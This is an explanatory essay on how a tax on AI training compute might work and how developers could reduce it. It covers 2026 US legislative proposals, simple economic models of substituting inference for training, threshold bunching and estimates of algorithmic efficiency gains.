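# How AI developers might avoid a tax on training compute: better algorithms, distillation and inference scaling

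## What a levy on training compute is and what it is meant to do

A levy on training compute is a tax on the computation a developer uses to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Legislators and economists have proposed similar taxes to raise money from a fast-growing industry, and some supporters also hope that higher costs would slow AI development. A developer could respond by training less or by finding ways to build an equally capable model with less of the taxed computation. The levy's effects would depend largely on how much developers could reduce that computation without making their models less capable.

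Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or fragments of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the finished weights. The legal definition in force determines whether that total includes later tuning or abandoned attempts.

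Inference is the computation that a finished model performs when someone uses it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. A model with 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs roughly 10^24 FLOP to train. Writing a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so inference compute would equal training compute only after more than five billion such answers, a volume that popular models do reach.

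### Why more training compute has meant more capability

Developers spend so much on training because the return on it has been unusually predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Such a formula is called a scaling law. Theirs gives the model's average prediction error, or loss, L, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

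L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the error that training can still remove, and they shrink as the model and its training text grow. For the model above, with 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, they add up to about 0.23, and the predicted loss is 1.92. Making both quantities ten times larger raises training compute a hundredfold, to about 10^26 FLOP. This cuts the sum of the two terms roughly in half, to about 0.11, and lowers the predicted loss to 1.80.

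That is a lot of compute for a small-looking improvement. But lower loss has gone along with better performance at answering questions, writing programs and much else, and for years developers found the extra compute worthwhile. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, re-examined the fit in 2024 and obtained different constants, under which the error falls slightly faster. Two other limits of the formula matter more for a tax. It predicts only loss, not which skills appear at which loss, and it describes one way of training, so a better method changes the constants.

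### An illustrative price

Suppose compute costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then costs $100 million. A levy of 100 percent adds another $100 million, so the developer pays $200 million in total.

These figures are illustrative, but the price is close to real ones. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, has a rated speed of just under 10^15 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, one chip delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Rents of $2 to $3 an hour, common for the H100 in 2025, work out at roughly $1.40 to $2.10 per 10^18 FLOP. Nvidia's next generation of chips does more than twice as much in an hour, and reaches $1 per 10^18 FLOP at a rent of a little over $3. Chip rents fluctuate considerably, and a company that owns its chips has different costs from one that rents them. The $100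 million excludes salaries, data and the experiments that precede a large run. A different price would change the dollar amounts in proportion.

A legislature could set the levy as a fixed sum per FLOP or as a percentage of what the compute costs. If 10^18 FLOP costs $1, a fixed levy of $1 per 10^18 FLOP is the same as a 100 percent levy. If better hardware then halves the price of compute, the fixed levy stays at $1, which is now 200 percent of the cost, while the 100 percent levy falls to 50 cents.

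### Why compute attracts tax designers

Training compute is easier to measure than how dangerous or useful a model is, because it leaves physical traces. On the H100 figures above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. A cluster that size has invoices, an address and an electricity supply. Some laws already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26.

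The spending is also large and concentrated in a few companies. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts this year's data-center spending by hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing on the largest scale, at roughly $700 billion. A tax office can monitor a few dozen firms more easily than every business that has a chatbot.

Taxation also has institutional advantages. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University point out that firms already know how to file and pay taxes, that governments already know how to audit them, and that taxing a measurable activity does not require anyone to prescribe how an AI system should work. In the United States, a tax bill can also pass the Senate by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most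 other bills need sixty votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen are less optimistic about drawing the boundary of the tax base, the quantity on which the tax falls. For example, utilities can report how much electricity a building uses, but it is much harder to separate out the share used for AI.

For those worried about the dangers of AI, a levy on training compute taxes a measurable proxy for harm instead of the harm itself. People disagree about how good a proxy compute still is.

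### Raising money and reducing danger

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for rushing to choose a tax before deciding what it should do. This criticism is a serious one for a levy on training compute, because the same response by developers can count as a success or a failure depending on the levy's purpose.

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity by pricing it, to redistribute costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. Redistribution and oversight both need revenue, so levies can be grouped here into two kinds. A revenue levy is meant to raise money. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to change behavior by charging the polluter, or the developer, for harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

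Suppose a revenue levy funds an international inspectorate for large training runs, which needs $1 billion a year, and the industry makes ten runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. At the illustrative rate, the levy raises exactly that amount. If every developer then learns to build the same model with half the compute, receipts fall to $500 million. Economists call this substitution, the replacement of a taxed input by something else. The inspectorate can ask for a broader tax base or a higher rate, though a higher rate gives developers more reason to economize. The shortfall is a nuisance familiar to finance ministries from taxes on fuel and tobacco, and a modest levy that developers hardly bother to avoid may still raise enough revenue.

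A corrective levy on training compute is meant to reduce the danger that comes from more capable models, so its revenue doesn't show whether it is working. Developers who halve their compute might accept weaker models, as the levy's designers intended, or they might still produce equally capable ones, which would leave the danger unchanged. Revenue falls by the same amount in both cases, so someone has to examine the models to know which has happened.

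Substitution can even be the purpose of a tax. Faivre and Cen list more efficient training and inference among the responses they would welcome to a tax on data centers' electricity or water, because the harm that tax addresses is the resource use itself. A developer that trains the same model with half the power halves that harm. The same engineering work would be avoidance if the tax were aimed at dangerous capabilities.

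### What legislators had proposed by the end of 2026

The most developed American plan comes from Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. His staff's white paper of August 2026 proposed taxing the gross receipts of data-center operators at a "low single-digit rate" and using the money first to help people whom AI harms economically. The draft text followed on October 23. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would impose an excise tax on operators and remove several tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, the immediate write-off of equipment. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the rate is still "to be determined" and would be higher for data centers that hyperscalers use. In a rival paper,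 Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposes a rate of 10 percent.

It is unclear how much support the draft has. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by the law firm Akin, says that Senators Schumer, Bennet and Warren released the tax draft with Wyden. The committee's announcement names them as co-sponsors only of a companion bill on unemployment insurance.

A plain tax on receipts would miss a company that trains a model in its own data center, because the company sells nothing while training it. Under Wyden's plan, the committee staff therefore want to assign the largest operators a minimum level of receipts, based on part of the cost of buildings and equipment, running costs such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin. The tax would then apply to training on the same terms as inference, storage or any other use of the building. If the rate were 3 percent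 and the assigned receipts matched the $100 million cost of the illustrative run, the tax would be $3 million. A developer would have some reason to use less data-center capacity overall, but no reason to shift work from training to inference.

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has proposed a new tax on AI companies based on the energy used by the data centers that power AI (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). "The bigger the data center, the more they pay," she wrote (quoted in Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). She wants the tax to relieve household electricity bills and spread the gains from AI. At an assumed rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, and about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including cooling and the rest of the server, the tax on the illustrative run would be less than $1 million.

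A third group of proposals would tax tokens. In August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 10044, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", in the words of its official title. Large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever tax is higher. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the rates would be 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and both would rise with unemployment above that level. The proceeds would fund public jobs. The tax is also meant to offset part of the tax advantage that companies get when they replace workers with machines, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar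 Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Because AI companies earn revenue mainly when customers use their models, this tax would fall far more on inference than on training.

### Whether anyone taxes training compute today

No American jurisdiction appears to tax training compute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogs local, state and federal options, some in force and some still ideas, and none of its 34 headings is a tax on training compute as such. The nearest are taxes on chips, cloud computing, data-center electricity and tokens. A chip tariff, for example, applies whether the chips are later used to train models or to run them.

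Some related taxes exist. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe to be the first US tax directly on data centers' electricity use. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes the deal as a trade in which the state keeps its investment incentives but taxes electricity as a reasonable proxy for the costs that data centers impose on others. Maryland has a 3 percent tax on many data services, which technology companies have asked the legislature to narrow (Talwani 2026, *Tech Cos. Pitch $200M Change To Md. Data Services Tax*). Neither tax singles out training. Ramzanali's catalog covers only the US. No foreign tax on training compute is widely known, though a legal survey would give better evidence of whether one exists.

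### The opponents

The most direct criticism of a compute tax is *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF argues that the tax would push investment abroad and raise the cost of AI, which would slow the productivity growth that AI could bring, especially in small firms. It also argues that the tax would do little to protect government revenue, because it calculates that labor's share of national income would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax receipts fell. Finally, it argues that the mass unemployment the tax would address is unlikely, since at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation.

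The points about revenue and unemployment count against a levy meant to replace lost payroll taxes or support displaced workers, but not against one meant to reduce danger. The productivity argument does count against a levy meant to reduce danger, and its designers would have to weigh the lost productivity against whatever risk the levy removed.

Other critics focus on the Wyden draft. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even a low single-digit rate could raise the total tax on data centers above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country. A tax on receipts ignores costs, so a 3 percent tax would take 30 percent of the profit of an operator with a 10 percent margin, before any other tax. The Tax Foundation objects to denying data centers the write-offs that other industries keep, and fears that investment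 would go overseas.

The objection that companies would relocate applies to both kinds of levy. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, argues in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxing AI would slow development at home or move it to other countries, especially China. ITIF adds that companies already look to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as American communities resist new data centers. This shows that companies can build elsewhere, but not how many would do so because of a tax of a given size. Wyden's staff expect America's lead in infrastructure and various non-tax barriers to keep some of the business in the country, and they have left open how to treat foreign data centers. In November President Trump, who wants data centers built at home, threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build them abroad. He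 gave no details, and according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan.

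## How a tax on one input changes the way a model is built

A developer that stays in the country and keeps building models can respond to a tax in three ways, which Faivre and Cen illustrate with a tax on the electricity AI uses. It can do less of the taxed activity, for example by designing models that give shorter answers. It can substitute, for example by replacing part of its system with an algorithm that needs less computation. Or it can pass the cost on through higher prices, which reduces the activity indirectly if customers then buy less. Faivre and Cen count substitution as a success for a corrective tax only if it lowers net harm, so the tax fails if the harm merely moves outside the tax base.

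When training compute is taxed, its closest untaxed substitute is inference compute. A developer can train a model less and let it work longer on each question. How well this works depends on the task, but a simple economic model shows how strongly a tax would push a developer toward it.

### A developer with a fixed target

Let T be training compute and I the inference compute per query, where a query is one question or task from a user. Suppose that

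capability = a ln T + b ln I

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of training compute then adds the same amount to capability (0.69a), and each doubling of inference compute adds 0.69b. Suppose also that the model will answer Q queries over its life, that both kinds of compute have the same price, and that the levy rate is t. In units of that price,

cost = (1 + t)T + QI

The developer pays for training once and for inference Q times. The cheapest way to reach a given capability is to shift compute between the two until the last dollar spent on either adds equally to capability. With the levy, an extra dollar of training adds a / ((1 + t)T), and an extra dollar of inference, spread over all the queries, adds b / (QI). When these are equal,

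(1 + t)T / (QI) = a / b

so spending on training, tax included, is always a/b times spending on inference. If the developer must keep capability where it was, a levy therefore multiplies T by (1 + t)^(−b/(a+b)) and I by (1 + t)^(a/(a+b)).

Suppose a = b and the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million before tax. Suppose also that the model answers 50 billion queries at 2 × 10^15 FLOP each, roughly what a thousand-token answer takes from a model of that size, so that inference also costs $100 million. A 100 percent tax on training compute multiplies T by 1/√2 and I by √2, so training compute falls by 29 percent and inference compute per query rises by 41 percent. The developer pays $283 million in total, compared with $300 million if it had changed nothing.

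Total compute rises by 6 percent. The developer was already using the least compute that could reach the same capability, so any other mix of training and inference needs more. Critics of compute taxes object to this waste. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, writes for the Cato Institute that taxes on inputs reward firms for minimizing whatever is taxable instead of producing efficiently. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, cites a result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should avoid taxing goods that firms use to make other goods. In the example, the tax raises $71 million and wastes $12 million on extra compute. That is a real cost for a tax meant to raise revenue. It might be worth paying to reduce harm, but only if the new mix of training and inference is less dangerous than the old one.

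The levy's effect depends on how a developer splits its spending between training and inference. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), commercial frontier systems usually use more compute in deployment than in training. If inference takes three-quarters of the spending before the levy, the same 100 percent levy cuts training compute by 41 percent and raises inference per query by only 19 percent. A developer with many customers already has a large inference budget, so it can make up for the lost training with a proportionally small increase in inference.

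The developer has good reason to raise its prices, because each query now costs 41 percent more to answer. Raising them further to recover the levy may only lose customers, since the levy is a sunk cost once the model is trained. If higher prices reduced the number of queries, Q, by 10 percent, training compute would fall by another 5 percent, because a better-trained model would save money on fewer queries.

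### A developer that can settle for less

Now suppose the developer can choose any level of capability, and each extra unit is worth a constant V dollars. The developer trains until the last dollar spent on training brings in one dollar, which happens at T = aV / (1 + t). Inference is I = bV / Q, which does not depend on the tax. A 100 percent tax halves T and leaves I unchanged, so capability falls by 0.69a, as much as if the developer had halved an untaxed run.

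| Case, with a = b | Training compute | Levy | Inference compute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 100 percent levy, no response | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| 100 percent levy, capability fixed | $71 million | $71 million | $141 million | $283 million |
| 100 percent levy, capability chosen freely | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |

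Economists would divide the fall in training compute from $100 million to $50 million into two effects. The substitution effect is the fall to $71 million, which comes from using less training and more inference to reach the same capability. The scale effect is the remaining fall to $50 million, which comes from building a weaker model. In this economic model, the two effects cancel exactly for inference, because substitution raises it by 41 percent and the smaller scale brings it back to its original level.

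A developer with a fixed budget of $200 million reaches the same result. It still spends half its budget on training, but $50 million of that $100 million now goes to tax.

### What holds the target in place

Whether a tax reduces capability depends heavily on what the developer is trying to do. If a hospital will buy only a system that reaches a certain accuracy, a slightly weaker one earns nothing from that hospital, so the developer will buy whatever mix of compute reaches that accuracy, as long as the contract remains profitable. A developer with a fixed budget can't spend more to offset the tax, so its model may end up less capable.

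A race between laboratories also tends to fix their target. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each has limited compute, so using more for research leaves less for customer services or safety work. With illustrative numbers from a published scenario, the racing laboratories complete in 18 months a period of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. Most of the extra incentive to hurry comes from competition for the prize. Gan does not study a tax, but the model suggests why a racing laboratory would rather pay more for inference than fall behind.

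In a race, though, each developer's target depends on its rivals. If every competitor pays the tax, all of them could train less without losing their places. But a domestic developer whose main rival is abroad and pays nothing still has to match that rival. Gan finds something similar for voluntary restraint. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

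Even a large cut in compute might delay progress only slightly. In Gan's calibration, a developer that halves the share of its compute going to research takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because its stock of compute doubles every six months, and because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. These assumptions describe an unusually fast period of development, and research compute includes experiments as well as the final training run. Still, the result suggests that halving T would not necessarily halve the pace of progress.

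Real developers probably fall somewhere between the two cases. A well-funded frontier company looks more like the developer with a fixed target, and a university laboratory with a grant looks more like the one with a fixed budget.

### Small levies

A 1 percent levy would barely change how a model is built. At fixed capability and with a = b, it cuts training compute by about 0.5 percent, and a developer free to choose its capability would cut by about 1 percent. The levy would raise roughly $10 million a year from ten runs of 10^26 FLOP. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided a similar amount, up to $10 million, in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. If the levy funded such an office, substitution at fixed capability would cost it about $50,000 a year.

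A tax would have to be very high to force large changes. Under the formula, a developer would cut training compute tenfold at fixed capability only if (1 + t) = 100, which is a tax of 9,900 percent. Long before the tax reached that rate, the developer would probably move, give up or find a better method.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that developers can substitute smoothly between training and inference, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.7 and the same equal shares, a 100 percent tax would cut training compute by 21 percent instead of 29 percent. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives estimates between 0.68 and 0.75 for the trade-off between the number of training steps and the size of the model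 on classification tasks. These estimates are weak evidence for preferring 0.7 to 1, because that trade-off is only loosely related to the one between training and inference, and the functional form behind the estimates cannot yield an elasticity above 1.

Developers could also replace some compute with people, for example by hiring more researchers to choose experiments carefully. Estimates of how easily they could do this vary widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor of 2.58 when it counts raw compute, but one indistinguishable from zero when it counts experiments at the scale of frontier models. If each input took half the budget, an elasticity of 2.58 would mean that doubling the price of compute cuts its use by two-thirds at constant output, while an elasticity of zero would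 mean no change in use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests an inexpensive first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Adding the two logarithms also implies that training has no effect on what an extra unit of inference achieves. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes a simplified system in which better training makes repeated attempts more productive, so cutting training hurts performance more than the formula suggests. In another simplified system, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra inference beats extra training when the developer has a reliable way to score candidate answers and the task is easy enough. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites an estimate that most individual techniques can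 shift compute between training and inference by at most one or two orders of magnitude without changing performance. The 100 percent tax changes each quantity by a factor of only 1.4, well within that range.

In practice a developer chooses among a few designs, and a tax can change that choice abruptly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) compares models of equal quality, where one costs more to train but less to run. That model is cheaper overall only above a break-even volume of output. Suppose the extra training costs $20 million and saves 40 cents per million tokens, so the developer breaks even at 50 trillion tokens. A 100 percent tax doubles the cost of the extra training and raises the break-even point to 100 trillion. A developer expecting to generate 70 trillion tokens would switch to the model with less training, while one expecting 200 trillion would keep the more heavily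 trained model and pay the tax.

The model also has a single developer and a fixed set of methods. A better method can reduce the tax bill without changing the product. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing tokens, raises this objection to taxes on FLOP. A tax gives developers a reason to look for such methods, but the formula cannot predict whether they will find any.

### Cutoffs and per-unit rates

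The calculations so far charge every FLOP at the same rate, but AI rules often apply only above a compute threshold. Like the European and Californian rules, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had such a threshold. It required developers to notify the government before building a model using more than 10^26 operations (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). These are regulatory duties, but a duty that costs money gives a developer much the same incentive as a tax.

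Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes between a notch, a threshold where the amount someone owes jumps, and a kink, where only the rate on further units jumps. Both can cause bunching, in which people or firms cluster at the threshold.

Suppose a levy of 100 percent applies to the whole training run once it exceeds 10^26 FLOP, creating a notch, or a jump in the tax owed at the threshold. A developer that would otherwise have spent $120 million on a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and another $120 million on inference can stop training just below the threshold and reach the same capability by using 20 percent more inference compute per query. Its total compute cost rises from $240 million to $244 million, but it avoids a levy of $120 million.

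If developers can choose their capability freely, the notch affects even larger runs. In the same model, every developer that would have trained with between 10^26 and about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP stops just below the cutoff. Developers that planned larger runs pay the tax and halve them. As a result, nobody trains with between 10^26 and about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the government collects nothing from developers that stay below the cutoff.

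A tax only on the FLOP above 10^26 creates a kink. Runs planned at between 1 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP still bunch at the cutoff, but larger runs shrink gradually and leave no gap in run sizes. In this example, a per-unit tax starting with the first FLOP halves every run. Developers have no reason to bunch because no particular size brings an extra saving.

Car manufacturers have faced a notch like this for decades. The US Gas Guzzler Tax charges $4,500 for a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 for one rated at 14.4. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) counted 150 models just on the favorable side of such thresholds between 1991 and 2009, and 99 just on the other side. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of a split this uneven would be less than one in a thousand. Light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, showed no such pattern in the years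 the researchers could check. Manufacturers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with thinner lubricants, small aerodynamic parts or reprogrammed gears. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that these adjustments near the thresholds made society worse off on balance.

A developer can probably hit a compute threshold more precisely than a manufacturer can hit a fuel rating, because it can plan the length of a training run and stop the run at any time. Several writers expect developers to respond to thresholds. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle and think firms would restructure around them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that cutoffs could encourage developers to game their compute counts, though Cohere builds models and so has an interest in the matter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) says its forecasts may be too high if regulation makes models above a threshold less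 attractive to release. These are all predictions, unlike the evidence from cars, which shows what manufacturers did.

Still, cutoffs spare small developers and are easy to understand and administer. Sallee and Slemrod also cite an older simulation by Blinder and Rosen in which a subsidy with a single notch sometimes did more per dollar than a proportional one, because it wasted less money on people who would have bought the product anyway.

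### Compute prices and spending on safety

A levy could also change how carefully developers work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study competitors that buy compute at a common price and divide it between performance and safety. Write X_p and X_s for the two amounts. Performance p and safety s are then

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α / p^θ

Here, s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone.

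For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ > α/β. The higher price helps when performance is outpacing safety, but hurts when its main effect is to make safety work unaffordable. Suppose each developer responds to a higher price by halving both of its compute budgets, which multiplies s by (1/2)^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. With θ = 2, odds of 4 become 5.7, and each developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent. With θ = 0.5, the odds drop to 3.4 and the chance falls to 77 percent.

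Nobody knows which side of the line AI development is on. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with compute according to a power law, and acknowledge that there is much less evidence for this than for the same claim about performance. They could not prove their claims algebraically, so they solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in every test. Developers in the model choose once, cannot enter or leave the race, and use compute as their only input.

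Starting from equal prices, making compute cheaper for one developer can at first make a disaster more likely. The discount reliably lowers the risk only when it is so large that the others can hardly compete. A tax creates unequal prices if it exempts some developers or if foreign rivals escape it.

In this model, the tax raises the price of safety and performance alike, as a levy on all compute would. A levy on training compute might burden safety work less in some respects, since testing a finished model is inference and would not be taxed. But developers also make models safer by training them further, which would be taxable unless the law exempted it. Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on every form of training could discourage companies from tuning a purchased model to their own needs, even where the tuning is beneficial.

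## More capability from each operation

A developer can also reduce its tax on training compute by training an equally good model with fewer operations. Unlike a shift toward inference, this saves money even without a tax, so developers were already doing it on a large scale before anyone proposed one. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per FLOP. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. A developer that adopts the method and uses as much compute as before has tripled its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date.

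### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from changing a network's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. The largest change of the past decade was the switch from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which handles all the tokens of a passage at once during training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates from translation tests that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute to reach the same quality.

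Other gains come from the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each error) or other parts of the training recipe. Most of these gains are much smaller. Layer normalization, for example, keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and in one early test it cut the number of training steps by about 40 percent. Better data also counts as algorithmic efficiency, because a model learns more per operation when its training text has been cleaned of duplicates and junk.

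Some improvements save time without saving operations. FlashAttention reorganizes how a chip moves data between its fast and slow memory, which makes attention, a central part of a transformer, run two to four times faster with roughly the same number of FLOP. A developer using it would owe about the same under a fixed levy per FLOP, but less under a levy charged as a percentage of its compute bill, because it would need the chips for less time.

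### How a mixture of experts saves operations

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through every parameter. Many of those parameters are in feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with several smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to only one or two experts, so the others do no computation for that token.

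Only the parameters that a token passes through add to training compute. The earlier model with 90 billion parameters is dense and needs about 10^24 FLOP. Suppose 60 billion of those parameters are in feed-forward blocks, and the developer divides each block into eight experts and uses two of them per token. Each token then passes through 15 billion feed-forward parameters and the 30 billion others, or 45 billion in total. Training takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the developer owes half as much under a levy per FLOP.

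Not all of that is a gain in efficiency, since the sparse model would probably be somewhat weaker than the dense one. A fair comparison holds performance fixed. Sanderson and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which a sparse model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a dense Llama 2 model with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of 2.5 times. Their own estimate is higher, at 7 to 11 times, but the upper figure compares two models that also differed in other ways. After reviewing the literature, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about 2 times in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

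Sparse models have hardware requirements that a FLOP count doesn't measure. The developer still has to store all 90 billion parameters on its chips and move data between the chips quickly, which takes more memory and better networking than a dense model with 45 billion parameters would.

### How fast the required compute has fallen

Researchers usually measure efficiency by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, with 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. The result depends heavily on the chosen performance level. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the measured pace could differ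 by a factor of about ten between an easy target and a hard one. Early models can reach an easy target by using more compute, which makes the gains from later methods look smaller.

For language models, the usual figure has been a threefold gain per year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered test results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow over time, even when the real numbers N and D stayed the same:

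N_eff = N · e^(g_N (Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D · e^(g_D (Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the rates of progress that best fit the data. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year, which most people round to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of using AI models.

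The agreement offers limited reassurance because the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the estimate, says that correcting this assumption could reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

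A newer estimate relies on tests of what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of the same generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

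The estimate's weak point is k, which measures how much compute adds to capability. If k is lower, better methods must explain more of the progress. Estimating k from the first two Llama generations gives annual gains from better methods of 5 and 4 times. The third generation gives 20 times, and the researchers don't know why it is so different. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50 times.

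Both estimates come from analyzing models that companies happened to build. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han instead trained their own models, combining public model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same period. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Newer data and recipes together gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year. These runs used a ten-millionth of the compute in the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP and left out synthetic data and reasoning training, so progress at the frontier was probably faster. They are still the most direct evidence that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

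### Catching up with a model that already exists

The highest figures measure how quickly developers can match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, examines models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen scores on a combined benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

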